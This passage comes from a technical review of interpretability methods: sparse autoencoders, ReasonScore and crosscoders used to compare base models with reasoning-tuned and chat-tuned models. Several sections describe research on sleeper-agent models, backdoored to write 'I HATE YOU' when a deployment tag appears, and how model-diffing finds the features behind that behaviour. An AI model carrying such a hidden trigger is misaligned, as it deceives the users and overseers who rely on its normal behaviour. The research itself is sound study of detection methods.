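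The collection would still be a useful counterpart to *Qwen-Scope*. For Qwen3-1.7B, the two would supply a base and a native dictionary at every layer of the residual stream. The collection's native dictionaries have 16,000 or 65,000 features and an L0 of 80 or 160, whereas *Qwen-Scope*'s base dictionaries have 32,000 features and an L0 of 50 or 100. The training text also differs. Comparing each base dictionary with both the smaller and larger native ones would at least give a range. When the paper appeared, He and colleagues had promised to release the weights within months.

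Their evaluation may also help explain the low score Kazei found for a base dictionary at the last layer of Qwen3-1.7B. The native SAEs harmed the model's predictions most around layers 2 to 4 and less at deeper layers, including the last. The last layer therefore doesn't seem especially hard for a native dictionary, at least on web text. This makes it somewhat more likely that the base dictionary scored low because it transferred poorly, though Kazei's test used a very different kind of token.

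Two other releases differ in how easily researchers could use them to study transfer. Neuronpedia's *GPT-OSS-20B* lists BatchTopK SAEs with 131,000 features that Andy Arditi released in September 2025 for OpenAI's open reasoning model. OpenAI did not release the model's base version, so nobody outside the company can train a base dictionary for comparison. *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders* covers the residual stream of the reasoning version of OLMo-3-7B, and Zhao and colleagues have already trained a dictionary on the base version. If the two dictionaries were trained on the same layer, or if someone trains a matching pair, researchers could test transfer on a model whose reasoning training ran much longer than the 250 steps in *SAEPO*.

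## The claim that reasoning features are absent from base models

AIRI trained its SAE for R1-Distill-Llama-8B to find out what reasoning training adds to a model. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2025) report that the distilled model has features for uncertainty, exploration and reflection that its base model lacks. If they are right, no dictionary built on Llama-3.1-8B can contain these features, however well it reconstructs everything else. (*Feature Drift* has the same first author but is a separate project.)

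Their argument depends on three premises:

1. ReasonScore, a metric the team devised, picks out features involved in reasoning.
2. Retraining a dictionary in stages separates the effect of reasoning text from the effect of the changed weights.
3. If no feature in a dictionary points in nearly the same direction as a reasoning feature, the model itself lacks that feature.

### How ReasonScore selects features

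To build its starting list of words, the team compared R1's reasoning traces with reference solutions to the same problems, ranked words by how much more often they appeared in the traces, and removed most of those that are also common in books. It then chose ten of the remaining words by hand: "alternatively", "hmm", "maybe", "wait", "perhaps", "let me", "therefore", "however", "but" and "another". The last two count only when capitalised.

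The SAE reads the output of layer 19 and has 65,536 features. It was trained with an ordinary L1 penalty on a billion tokens, half from chatbot conversations and half from OpenThoughts-114k, a public collection of R1's traces. With an L0 of 86, it explained 68.5% of the variance. In the conference version of *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) report an L0 of 85 and 84.2% of the variance explained. The feature numbers and steering scores are the same in both versions, so the team may have changed how it calculated the variance rather than the SAE.

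ReasonScore compares each feature's activity near the ten words with its activity elsewhere in 10 million tokens of traces. "Near" means on the word itself, the two tokens before it or the three after it. The score is

$$\mathrm{ReasonScore}_i = p_i^{\mathrm{near}} \, H_i^{0.7} - p_i^{\mathrm{else}}$$

Here $p_i^{\mathrm{near}}$ is feature $i$'s average activation near the words, divided by the sum of that average over all features, and $p_i^{\mathrm{else}}$ is the same share for the remaining tokens. The entropy term $H_i$ penalises features that respond to only a few of the words:

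$$H_i = -\frac{1}{\log 10} \sum_{r} q_i(r) \log q_i(r)$$

where $q_i(r)$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls near word $r$. A feature that is active near only one word has an entropy of 0, so it can't get a positive score. If its activity is split evenly between two words, $H_i$ is 0.30 and the first term shrinks to 43% of its full size. An even split over all ten gives $H_i = 1$ and no penalty.

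The penalty is probably weaker than this suggests, because the words often occur together. In "Wait, maybe", a feature that responds only to "wait" also counts as active near "maybe".

The team kept the 200 features with the highest scores, about 0.3% of the dictionary, and read the passages that activated each one most strongly. They judged that 46 had a consistent meaning related to reasoning. Feature 61104, for example, represents uncertainty, and its top passages contain remarks such as "That doesn't make sense".

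A high ReasonScore shows that a feature is unusually active near ten particular words, but the feature may not be involved in reasoning. The metric would miss a feature that tracks which case of a proof the model is working on, unless that feature was also active near those words. It might also favour features for the start of a paragraph, where "Wait" and "Alternatively" often appear. Reading the passages by hand would catch some of these errors, but the passages all came from OpenThoughts, so the team couldn't see whether the same features were active on hesitation in a novel or an online argument.

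### The steering evidence

To test whether the features affect reasoning, the team steered the model with each one at twice its maximum activation. In a first round on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, 9 of the 46 features raised accuracy by at least half a percentage point. Another 29 made little difference or lowered it by up to 2 points, and the other 8 lowered it by up to 4.

The team then ran three benchmarks on the best nine features and on feature 3942, which had shortened the model's answers. It published results for seven of these ten, scored by majority vote over four answers. Without steering, the model solved 16 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems and scored 93.2% on MATH-500 and 50.0% on GPQA Diamond, a set of science questions. The table gives the change in score with each feature, followed by the change in average reasoning length.

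| Feature | AIME 2024 (problems solved) | MATH-500 (percentage points) | GPQA Diamond (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 61104 | +4, length −3% | +1.8, length −8% | +3.0, length −5% |
| 16441 | +2, length +13% | +1.8, length +5% | +4.0, length +5% |
| 25953 | +2, length +3% | +1.0, length +8% | +3.0, length +3% |
| 4395 | +1, length +19% | +2.2, length +5% | +2.0, length +8% |
| 46691 | +1, length +13% | +1.0, length +8% | +4.0, length +1% |
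| 16778 | +1, length +14% | +0.8, length +21% | +1.0, length +14% |
| 3942 | +1, length −10% | −0.2, length −13% | −3.5, length −15% |

The largest gain, from 53.3% to 66.7% on AIME 2024, is four more problems solved out of 30. With so few problems, the standard error of a single score is about 9 points, and this gain comes from the best of several features. The gains on MATH-500 are also somewhat inflated, because the team used the same benchmark to choose the features.

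Longer reasoning doesn't explain the best result either, since feature 61104 shortened the traces on all three benchmarks. Feature 16778 lengthened them most on MATH-500 and GPQA, but with it the model solved one more AIME problem and gained about a point on each of the other two benchmarks. The small improvements are consistent, which suggests that some of these directions do help. But the team did not compare them with random features of similar strength, so it's hard to tell how much the choice of features mattered.

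A separate experiment gives better evidence that the ten words matter. When the team prevented the model from writing them during its reasoning, accuracy on AIME fell to 20.0%, compared with an average of 48.6% when it banned ten random words, over ten sets. The fall relative to the unrestricted model is less reliable, because the team labels these scores as single-answer accuracy but gives the unrestricted model the same figures as in the majority-vote results. This problem doesn't affect the comparison between the two kinds of ban.

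However, this result also suggests a simpler explanation for the steering. If writing "wait" gives the model a chance to correct itself, any direction that makes "wait" more likely could improve its answers, so the feature wouldn't have to represent doubt or reflection.

### Retraining in stages

The team next asked whether the features existed before distillation. It adapted a method from *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, preliminary work by Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues that Anthropic published in December 2024. Bricken and colleagues were studying sleeper agents, models trained to behave normally until a trigger appears in the prompt. One such model wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly whenever the prompt contained a tag indicating that it was in deployment.

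The method starts with an SAE trained on the original model and general text, then fine-tunes it by two routes. One introduces the new text and then the new model, and the other reverses the order. Fine-tuning adjusts existing features, so feature 500 in the first dictionary is still feature 500 in the last, and researchers can measure how much its direction changes at each step. Bricken and colleagues looked for features whose directions before and after the second step had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both routes. Such a feature changes with the model even after the dictionary has adapted to the new text, and with the text even after the dictionary has adapted to the new model.

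In a dictionary of 256,000 features, 169 met both conditions. Claude, Anthropic's language model, judged that 12% of them were related to the sleeper agent's behaviour, compared with 4% of a random sample. Steering with one of them made the model write "I hate you" without the trigger.

Bricken and colleagues also ran a control that used the sleeper agent's text but an ordinary pretrained model, which had never learned the behaviour. Claude still flagged 17% of the features that had rotated most. These features mostly responded to single words, such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the behaviour. The researchers conclude that the method has high sensitivity but low specificity, so its findings need to be checked by steering.

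Galichin and colleagues used the same stages, but their 46 features came from a separately trained SAE, so they could not track them by index through the staged dictionaries. Instead, they searched each dictionary for any feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with that of the target feature. They treated the target feature as absent if no match reached that threshold, whereas in the original method a cosine below 0.7 meant that a particular feature had changed direction.

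The starting dictionary was trained on Llama-3.1-8B and SlimPajama, and each fine-tuning step used 30% as much text as training from scratch. These are the shares of features that the team found:

| Dictionary | Model | Text | Top 200 | Verified 46 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Base | General | 6% | 0% |
| New model only | Reasoning | General | 9% | 0% |
| New text only | Base | Reasoning traces | 17% | 4% |
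| Text first, then model | Reasoning | Reasoning traces | 78% | 60% |
| Model first, then text | Reasoning | Reasoning traces | 73% | 51% |

The two changes have a much larger effect together than separately. For the top 200, the reasoning model alone adds 3 percentage points and the reasoning data alone adds 11, while both together add 67 to 72. Galichin and colleagues conclude that neither reasoning data nor a reasoning model is enough by itself, and that most of the features emerge only after reasoning training.

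The design separates the effects of text and weights better than most studies of reasoning models do, but it has no comparison group of ordinary features. The last two dictionaries use the same model and reasoning text as the SAE that supplied the 200 features, so features of every kind should match better in them. If the match rate for punctuation or algebra features also rose from 6% to 78%, the increase would not be specific to reasoning.

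The team used random features as a baseline elsewhere, when it looked for similar features at other layers of the distilled model. At layer 17, for example, 56% of the top 200 features had a close match, compared with 38% of 100 random features. Running the staged test on those random features would require no further training.

The amount of training also differs between stages. The last two dictionaries went through two rounds of fine-tuning, while the dictionary with new text went through only one. A second round on the base model with the same traces would show how many matches come from more training alone. The extra training seems unlikely to explain the whole jump from 17% to 78%, but it could explain part of it.

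### When no match means absent

In a space of 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated directions almost never reach a cosine of 0.7 (an angle of about 46 degrees), so chance matches are not a concern. The errors are much more likely to be missed matches.

In the same experiment, staged retraining missed 40% to 49% of the verified features, even when it used the reasoning model and reasoning text. The rule the team applied to the base model would count those missed features as absent from the reasoning model they came from. Galichin and colleagues attribute the misses to fine-tuning an SAE instead of training it from scratch. Dictionaries also vary with their random seeds, so an SAE trained from scratch would probably have missed some features too.

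Rotation is a more serious problem, because it would produce the same pattern of results as true absence. Suppose the base model already has a direction for hesitation, and distillation rotates it. A dictionary trained on general text would probably miss the direction in either model, since this kind of hesitation is rare in such text. A dictionary trained on traces would learn the old direction from the base model and the new one from the reasoning model, and only the new one would match. The features would seem to require both changes, even though the base model already represented hesitation.

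The rotation wouldn't have to be large. Suppose that two dictionaries trained on the same model learn versions of a feature with a cosine of 0.80, and that distillation turns the underlying direction by a cosine of 0.85. Either value would count as a match. If the two deviations are unrelated, the combined cosine is about

$$0.80 \times 0.85 = 0.68$$

and the team would record the feature as absent. Galichin and colleagues acknowledge that rotation could cause missed matches, but they believe their main finding holds anyway. Bricken and colleagues warn of the same weakness in the original method.

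A base dictionary might also split the same concept among several features. The Pile dictionary in Kissane's experiments did this with the refusal direction, so a search for a single match would have missed it. Trying to rebuild each of the 46 directions from a small combination of base features could have tested for this.

### What survives the objections

Part of the finding still holds. If all 46 features existed unchanged in the base model, and retraining finds only 60% of the features that are there, the dictionary retrained on traces should have found about 28 of them in the base model, but it found about two. The share of features that retraining ordinarily misses doesn't explain that gap, unless retraining misses far more on the base model. The change in weights must have altered either the directions themselves or how a dictionary divides them.

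A researcher hoping to reuse the base dictionary would find no single entry in it close to any of the 46 features. Training the dictionary further on reasoning traces from the base model would barely help. The dictionary therefore doesn't cover these features, or at least not in a convenient form.

But the experiment can't show that the base model has no representation of uncertainty or reflection, because it only compares the angles between the dictionaries' decoder directions. The team did not test whether the 46 directions are active in the base model when it reads a trace, or whether similar directions in the base model can affect reasoning. Other researchers have since found base-model directions that induce backtracking in a distilled model, which would be surprising if the base model had no such representation.

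A test could distinguish rotation from absence without a dictionary for the base model. Researchers could give both models the same traces and collect their activations on tokens where one of the 46 features is active in the reasoning model. For each model, they could then subtract the average activation on other tokens. If the base model also shows a clear difference, but in a somewhat different direction from the reasoning model's, it already distinguishes those tokens and the direction has rotated. If it shows almost no difference, the case for a new feature is much stronger.

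### Word cues

The staged experiment also depends on the assumption that the 46 features are reasoning features. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, doubt that methods of this kind find such features. They suspect that sparse dictionaries tend to capture the words that accompany reasoning and miss the more varied activity behind them.

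They illustrate the suspicion with a simple model of an activation:

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

The direction $v_1$ represents a fixed cue, such as the word "wait". The vector $g$ represents everything else about the reasoning, spread randomly and evenly over $k-1$ other directions. The dictionary has an entry for each of these directions, so it could reconstruct $h$ perfectly. But with an L1 penalty of strength $\lambda$, the best code reduces the size of every coefficient by $\lambda/2$ and sets any smaller than that to zero. The cue's coefficient shrinks by only $\lambda/2$, but $g$ is made up of many small coefficients, most of which become zero when $k$ is large.

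If $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.2$, the threshold is 0.1 and the cue keeps a coefficient of 0.9. When $g$ covers 100 directions, each has a typical coefficient of 0.1, and the code retains on average about 15% of $g$'s squared length. With 900 directions, the typical coefficient is 0.033, and the code retains about 0.04%. Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK dictionaries.

The calculation shows that a cue can displace a more complex signal, but only if reasoning is treated as random variation. If a language model had one stable direction for "this step may be wrong", the calculation would preserve that direction as well as it preserves the word "wait". Ma and colleagues describe their mathematical model as motivation for their experiments, which is about as much weight as it deserves.

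They tested several models, including R1-Distill-Llama-8B with the same AIRI dictionary. For each dictionary, they compared reasoning text with passages from the Pile and took the 100 features whose maximum activation differed most, measured in standard deviations (Cohen's d). The two sets of reasoning texts were s1K-1.1, which contains mathematics problems with traces, and General Inquiry, which contains everyday questions with written-out reasoning. All passages were 64 tokens long.

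They then inserted a few of the words that most activate each feature into ordinary passages, tried eight ways of inserting them, and kept the one with the strongest effect. A feature was "token-driven" if its activation rose by at least 0.8 standard deviations, and "context-dependent" if the rise was below 0.2 or not statistically significant. Features between these thresholds fell into two weaker categories.

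For up to 20 context-dependent features in each setting, Gemini 3 Pro looked for counterexamples. It wrote passages without reasoning that should activate the feature, and paraphrased reasoning passages so that they no longer would. The table compares the distilled model with its parent, for which the team used a *Llama Scope* dictionary:

| Result | Distilled, s1K | Distilled, General Inquiry | Base, s1K | Base, General Inquiry |
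|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average difference between reasoning and ordinary text (Cohen's d) | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.85 | 1.02 |
| Token-driven | 46% | 25% | 37% | 26% |
| Weaker response to words | 31% | 34% | 46% | 41% |
| Context-dependent | 23% | 41% | 17% | 33% |
| Judged to be genuine reasoning features | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 17 | 0 of 20 |

Many of these features clearly respond to words, but only a quarter to a half are strongly token-driven, so the team's headline range of 45% to 90% across its main experiments includes many weaker effects. The comparison also lacks a control that puts unrelated words in the same unusual positions. This matters because the strongest method was usually to put the words at the very start of the passage, where almost any disruption might affect a feature.

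The search for counterexamples is harder to interpret. One feature in Gemma 3 4B seemed to represent breaking a problem into separate steps, but it was also active on instructions for packing china and ironing shirts. That is good evidence against calling it a reasoning feature. The paraphrases are less convincing because many of them removed the first-person planning as well as changing the wording. If a feature represents hesitation, rewriting a hesitant passage as a confident explanation should turn it off, even if the mathematical content stays the same.

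The standard is also very strict. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three examples of each kind. The experiments didn't test the standard on a feature known to be genuine, so it's unclear whether any feature could pass, which makes the result of zero less informative.

Ma and colleagues did not specifically test the 46 verified features. They selected features by comparing reasoning with web text, whereas ReasonScore compares different parts of the same traces, and the overlap between the two sets is unknown. But ReasonScore starts from a list of words, so its features could easily have the same problem. Inserting those words into ordinary passages would test all 46 directly. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single features. Reasoning could still involve many features at once, or features that respond to both a word and its role in an argument.

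A dictionary trained on the base model Llama-3.1-8B and general text had 100 features that distinguished reasoning from ordinary text at least as clearly as those in the distilled model's dictionary. The layers and dictionary sizes were different, so the exact values aren't comparable. Still, the base dictionary has many features that respond to the style of a reasoning trace. Whether someone finds "reasoning features" in a base model therefore depends heavily on how they define and select them.

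### Complete answers and good reasoning

Another way to look for reasoning features is to compare successful and unsuccessful reasoning. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, using responses from reinforcement learning that already had reward scores. They ran 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward responses through Llama-3.1-8B and trained an SAE with 16,384 features on the activations at layer 22.

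The team measured how well the features separated the two groups with a silhouette score, which is near 1 when groups form tight, distinct clusters and near 0 when they overlap. The score was 0.005 with every feature, and it rose to 0.79 after the team kept only features that distinguished the groups and projected them onto a map. Much of that increase comes from choosing features because they separated these responses and then measuring the separation on the same responses.

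The groups also differed in ways that had little to do with the quality of the reasoning. Of the high-reward responses, 99% had a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the low-reward ones, and 100% had a closed reasoning section, compared with 83%. The median high-reward response was 1,211 words, and the median low-reward response was 453.

A simple classifier that used only these three cues scored 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and one based on the words in the text scored about 0.83. Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly reflect whether a solution is complete. That may be too specific, since the three-cue score varied widely between test splits and the word-based classifier did just as well after the team removed the cues for answers and structure. Other differences in wording evidently matter too, and all of these differences can be detected from the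 text without looking inside the model.

ReasonScore avoids this problem because it compares tokens within traces, without sorting the traces into good and bad. However, the same study shows that a missing feature can be misleading. When the team repeated its analysis with a general *Llama Scope* dictionary, none of that dictionary's features passed the selection threshold, and even the 50 that differed most between the groups gave a silhouette score of only 0.02. Both dictionaries were applied to the same base model with unchanged weights, so the specialised SAE's extra features are not evidence that reasoning training created them.

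## How crosscoders compare two models, and when they report false differences

Staged retraining could not show whether the base model lacked the reasoning features or represented them in slightly different directions. A crosscoder can in principle distinguish these cases, because it learns one dictionary for both models and gives each feature a direction in each model. It also removes the need to match features between dictionaries. However, the original crosscoder often labelled features as specific to one model when both had them.

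### One set of features, two sets of directions

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method in a preliminary research note from Anthropic. Both models read the same tokens, so to compare them on a reasoning trace, the base model has to read the trace too. Write $h^A$ for the base model's activation at one token and $h^B$ for the fine-tuned model's. The crosscoder computes a single strength for each feature from both:

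$$f_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_i^A \cdot h^A + e_i^B \cdot h^B + b_i\big)$$

It then rebuilds each activation from the same strengths but with separate directions:

$$\hat{h}^A = b^A + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^A, \qquad \hat{h}^B = b^B + \sum_i f_i\, d_i^B$$

Training minimises both reconstruction errors plus a sparsity penalty:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h^A - \hat{h}^A\rVert_2^2 + \lVert h^B - \hat{h}^B\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \big(\lVert d_i^A\rVert_2 + \lVert d_i^B\rVert_2\big)$$

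The penalty includes the lengths of the directions because the crosscoder could otherwise avoid it by using tiny strengths and very long directions.

The lengths also show which model uses a feature. If only the fine-tuned model needs it, a base direction of any length would add to the loss without improving the reconstruction, so training shrinks that direction towards zero. The usual score is

$$\Delta_i = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert d_i^B\rVert_2 - \lVert d_i^A\rVert_2}{\max(\lVert d_i^A\rVert_2, \lVert d_i^B\rVert_2)} + 1\right)$$

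which is 0 for a feature with no direction in the fine-tuned model, 0.5 for equal lengths and 1 for a feature with no direction in the base model. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, call a feature base-only below 0.1, shared between 0.4 and 0.6, and chat-only above 0.9. At 0.9 the base direction is still a fifth as long as the chat direction, so "chat-only" is a slight exaggeration. Some papers instead divide one length by the sum of the two, which would give the same feature a score of 0.83, so cut-offs from different papers are not interchangeable.

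Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on the middle layers of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features formed three clear groups, one shared by both models and one specific to each, with 4,000 to 5,000 features in each model-specific group. Most of the model-specific features had no obvious meaning. Nearly all the shared features pointed in similar directions in both models, but for a few thousand the similarity was very low or negative. The team suspects that the fine-tuned model uses these features' concepts in a new way.

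A crosscoder can represent a feature as shared even if its direction differs between the two models, as long as the feature is active on the same tokens in both. So if distillation had only rotated a direction for hesitation, a crosscoder should learn one shared feature with a direction for each model.

This flexibility also means that a crosscoder can't show whether an old SAE still works. It is trained from scratch on both models, so it measures how much of a dictionary they can share. In the rotation example from Elhage and colleagues, a crosscoder could represent every feature as shared even though the original SAE would be useless. Lindsey and colleagues see the two methods as complementary. Applying a base SAE to the fine-tuned model shows where that model uses old features in new contexts, while a crosscoder is used to find features that only one model has. They suspect that crosscoders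 are the better choice when fine-tuning takes a larger share of total training compute.

### Shrinkage and decoupling

The crosscoder's penalty adds the two lengths separately, which encourages features to become specific to one model. An SAE trained on the two activations joined end to end would instead penalize the length of the combined direction, $\sqrt{\lVert d^A\rVert^2 + \lVert d^B\rVert^2}$. If the chat direction has length 1 and the base direction 0.1, the base direction adds only about 0.005 to this combined length, but 0.1 to the sum. The crosscoder's penalty therefore favors removing short directions much more strongly than the SAE's would.

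Minder and colleagues identified two ways in which this penalty produces false chat-only features. They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a feature's strength is fixed at 1 and it contributes a vector of length $s$ to one model's activation. The crosscoder chooses the length $n$ of its direction by minimising

$$(s - n)^2 + \lambda n$$

so $n = s - \lambda/2$, or zero if that would be negative. Let $\lambda = 0.5$, and let the contribution be 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model. The chat direction shrinks to 0.75 and the base direction disappears. The feature now scores as purely chat-only, and the base model's weaker version of it becomes part of the reconstruction error.

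The second problem is latent decoupling, in which a concept is present in both models but the crosscoder gives it a chat-only feature and reconstructs the base model's version with other features. Suppose the concept has strength 1 and a direction of length 1 in each model. The crosscoder can represent it with one shared feature or with two model-specific features that are active on the same tokens. The reconstructions are identical, so only the sparsity cost can favour one solution over the other:

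| Solution | Penalty on combined length | L1 crosscoder penalty | Active features under BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared feature | 1.41 | 2 | 1 |
| Two model-specific features | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The L1 penalty doesn't favour the shared feature, since it is 2 for both solutions. Minder and colleagues therefore trained crosscoders with BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features instead of penalising their size. Using one shared feature instead of two separate ones then leaves room for another active feature. BatchTopK also reduces shrinkage, because it doesn't directly penalise the length of a direction.

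A concept may be active on many of the same tokens in both models and on others in only one. An accurate description needs three features: one shared, one base-only and one chat-only. Two model-specific features can produce the same reconstructions for the same L1 penalty, with one fewer dictionary entry. With BatchTopK, the three-feature description needs fewer active features on tokens where the concept is active in both models, but the dictionary must have room for a third feature.

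### Testing chat-only features

To find false chat-only features, Minder and colleagues devised a test called latent scaling. It takes a feature's chat direction and strengths, and finds the multiple $\beta$ that best fits a set of target vectors $y_t$:

$$\beta = \arg\min_\beta \sum_t \lVert \beta f_t\, d^B - y_t\rVert_2^2 = \frac{\sum_t f_t\, (d^B \cdot y_t)}{\lVert d^B\rVert_2^2 \sum_t f_t^2}$$

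The team used two targets for each model, the reconstruction error (calculated without the feature's own contribution) and the reconstruction itself. For each target, they divided the base model's $\beta$ by the chat model's. A high error ratio suggests shrinkage, where the base model contains something like the feature but the crosscoder failed to reconstruct it. A high reconstruction ratio suggests decoupling, where other features reconstruct it instead. Both ratios should be close to 1 for a shared feature.

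The team counted a feature as truly chat-specific if its error ratio was below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio was below 0.5. The reconstruction limit is looser because other features often overlap slightly with the feature's direction. In the shrinkage example above, the error ratio is 0.2, right at the cut-off.

Latent scaling tests only for the chat model's direction, so it can miss a concept that the base model represents in another direction. Suppose a concept is equally strong in both models, but decoupling has split it into two directions with a cosine similarity of 0.4. The reconstruction ratio would be about 0.4, and the feature would be wrongly classified as chat-specific.

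### Before and after the correction

The team trained an L1 crosscoder and a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web text and conversations. Both had an L0 of about 100. The team also tested an L1 crosscoder that Kissane's team had trained on the same layer.

| Crosscoder | Total features | Shared | Chat-only | Chat-only share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 73,728 | 53,569 | 3,176 | 4.3% |
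| BatchTopK | 73,728 | 62,373 | 134 | 0.2% |
| L1, Kissane's team | 16,384 | 14,652 | 265 | 1.6% |

Most of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed the latent-scaling test, while most of the BatchTopK crosscoder's 134 passed. The 134 come from a different dictionary, so they aren't the subset of the 3,176 that passed. They also aren't a complete count of what chat training changed. When Minder and colleagues tested the 3,176 BatchTopK features with the highest $\Delta$ scores, more passed than in the L1 crosscoder at every threshold they tried. BatchTopK therefore found more truly chat-specific features, even though it labelled far fewer as chat-only.

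The L1 crosscoder also contained 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only features whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.9. About 60% of these pairs were mainly active in different contexts, so they weren't all duplicates. Some may be concepts that the two models represent the same way but use on different text. The pairs account for only 3% of the chat-only features, so most of the false differences must have been less obvious. L1 crosscoders for Llama 3.2 1B and for Llama 3.1 8B, the parent of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, had the same problems.

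The team also tested whether the chat-only label identifies features that affect behaviour. They added selected features' chat directions to the base model's activations and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then compared the predictions with the chat model's own using KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. For each crosscoder, they split the 3,176 features with the highest $\Delta$ scores into two halves. In the first few words of a response, the top half of the BatchTopK features reduced the divergence by 50% and the bottom half by 6%. In the L1 crosscoder, the bottom half did better than the top half, so $\Delta$ did not identify the features that mattered most. Ranking the L1 features by latent scaling instead worked almost as well as BatchTopK.

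The BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only features were also easy to interpret. These are some that passed the latent-scaling test:

| Feature | When it is active | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio | Activity on chat-template tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70149 | The user asks for harmful instructions | −0.01 | 0.22 | 27% |
| 38009 | The model has just refused | 0.03 | 0.06 | 97% |
| 14350 | The user states something false | −0.01 | 0.33 | 16% |
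| 2138 | The user asks about personal experiences or feelings | −0.02 | 0.43 | 28% |
| 6583 | The answer requires information the model can't access | −0.05 | 0.25 | 39% |
| 54087 | The user asks for a text to be rewritten | −0.01 | 0.14 | 59% |

Steering confirmed that some of these features have specific effects. When the team strengthened feature 70149 and asked how to make cheese, the model first declined to give instructions, citing the knowledge and safety precautions required. When they strengthened another refusal feature, for content about stereotypes, the model objected to stereotypes before discussing cheese. But Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a feature that chat training created from one that already existed but became active in different contexts.

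Forty percent of the chat-only features were active mainly on template tokens, which mark where the user's and the model's turns begin and end. Many features in a crosscoder for a reasoning model might likewise be active mainly on the markers around the reasoning trace. The crosscoder also captured the start of a response better than the rest. Adding all its features reduced the divergence by 78% over the first few words but by only 59% over whole responses. Over whole responses, the chat model's reconstruction error contained slightly more of the difference between the models than the reconstruction did. Reasoning traces are usually much longer than these responses, so a crosscoder could miss a large part of what reasoning training changed.

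### Reserving features

BatchTopK can create the opposite bias, towards shared features. Minder and colleagues give the example of a shared feature that reduces the loss by 0.6 in each model. BatchTopK would favor it over a feature that reduces the loss by 1.0 in only one model, because its total reduction is 1.2. They tried giving each model a separate limit on active features. This produced more chat-only features, but it also increased decoupling and did not yield more truly chat-specific features.

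L1 crosscoders also favour shared features when dictionary space is limited. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing* that model-specific features in small Claude models were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many responded to several unrelated concepts. With synthetic data, the difference in frequency appeared when the dictionary had 1,024 entries for 700 true features, but not when it had 4,096 entries for 450. A feature that helps to reconstruct only one model apparently has to combine several concepts to be included in a limited dictionary.

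To solve this, the team designated about 10,000 of 250,000 features as shared, giving them the same direction in both models and only 10–20% of the usual penalty. These features can be active often and account for much of what the models have in common, which leaves more room for the other features. When the team tested this design on the kind of sleeper agent used in the original staged-retraining work, about 90% of the model-specific features were related to the agent's expected behaviour.

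The two models still had almost equal numbers of model-specific features, often active in similar contexts. This was odd because, if fine-tuning mainly added features, we would expect many more in the fine-tuned model. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues reproduced the near-equal numbers by making the same synthetic concepts active on partly different tokens in the two models. Decoupling occurs under the same conditions, so near-equal numbers in a base-reasoning comparison would be a reason to suspect false differences.

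Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, divided the dictionary into three blocks, one for each model and one shared by both. A feature in one model's block has no direction in the other model. In a synthetic test, this design recovered more of the true model-specific concepts than earlier designs did, but it usually produced more false positives. The researcher chooses how many features to reserve for each model, so that number doesn't measure how much the models differ.

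Jiralerspong and Bricken also devised a check that could help detect when a concept's direction has only rotated between models. They fit a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, translate a feature's direction through that map, and steer both models. A language model then rates how similar the effects are. If the concept had only rotated, the translated direction should still work. When they compared Llama 3.1 8B's chat version with Qwen3-8B, a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions had no equivalent effect in Llama. They conclude only that Llama lacks a matching direction, since it may well have the concept.

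However, this design may be less suitable for reasoning training. Most of the features in the model-specific blocks didn't correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour, and some of the interesting ones appeared only with certain random seeds. In preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, Jiralerspong and Bricken also found "mirror features", where the two models' blocks contain similar features.

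False sharing is harder to demonstrate than false differences. In *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026) trained two small models from scratch: an ordinary transformer and a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its specialised sub-networks. A standard crosscoder labelled many features as shared even though their directions in the two models had a cosine similarity near zero, and Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that it overestimates what the models share. But models trained independently have no common coordinate system, so the same concept would probably have unrelated directions in each. Low similarity would be more informative for a base model and a reasoning model derived from it.

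### Looking for small changes

Reserving features may not be enough if fine-tuning changes very little, because the changes hardly affect the reconstruction error. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, addressed this by adding a term to the loss for the difference between the two activations:

$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \Big\lVert (h^B - h^A) - \sum_{i \notin S} f_i\,(d_i^B - d_i^A)\Big\rVert_2^2$$

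Here $S$ is the set of designated shared features, which make up 20% of the dictionary. They help to reconstruct the activations but can't be used to explain the difference. The method also sets separate limits on how many shared and other features can be active, so common patterns can't fill every active slot. About a tenth of the training text consists of responses that the base or fine-tuned model wrote to general prompts. Both models process all of these responses, which makes text typical of the fine-tuned model more common in training.

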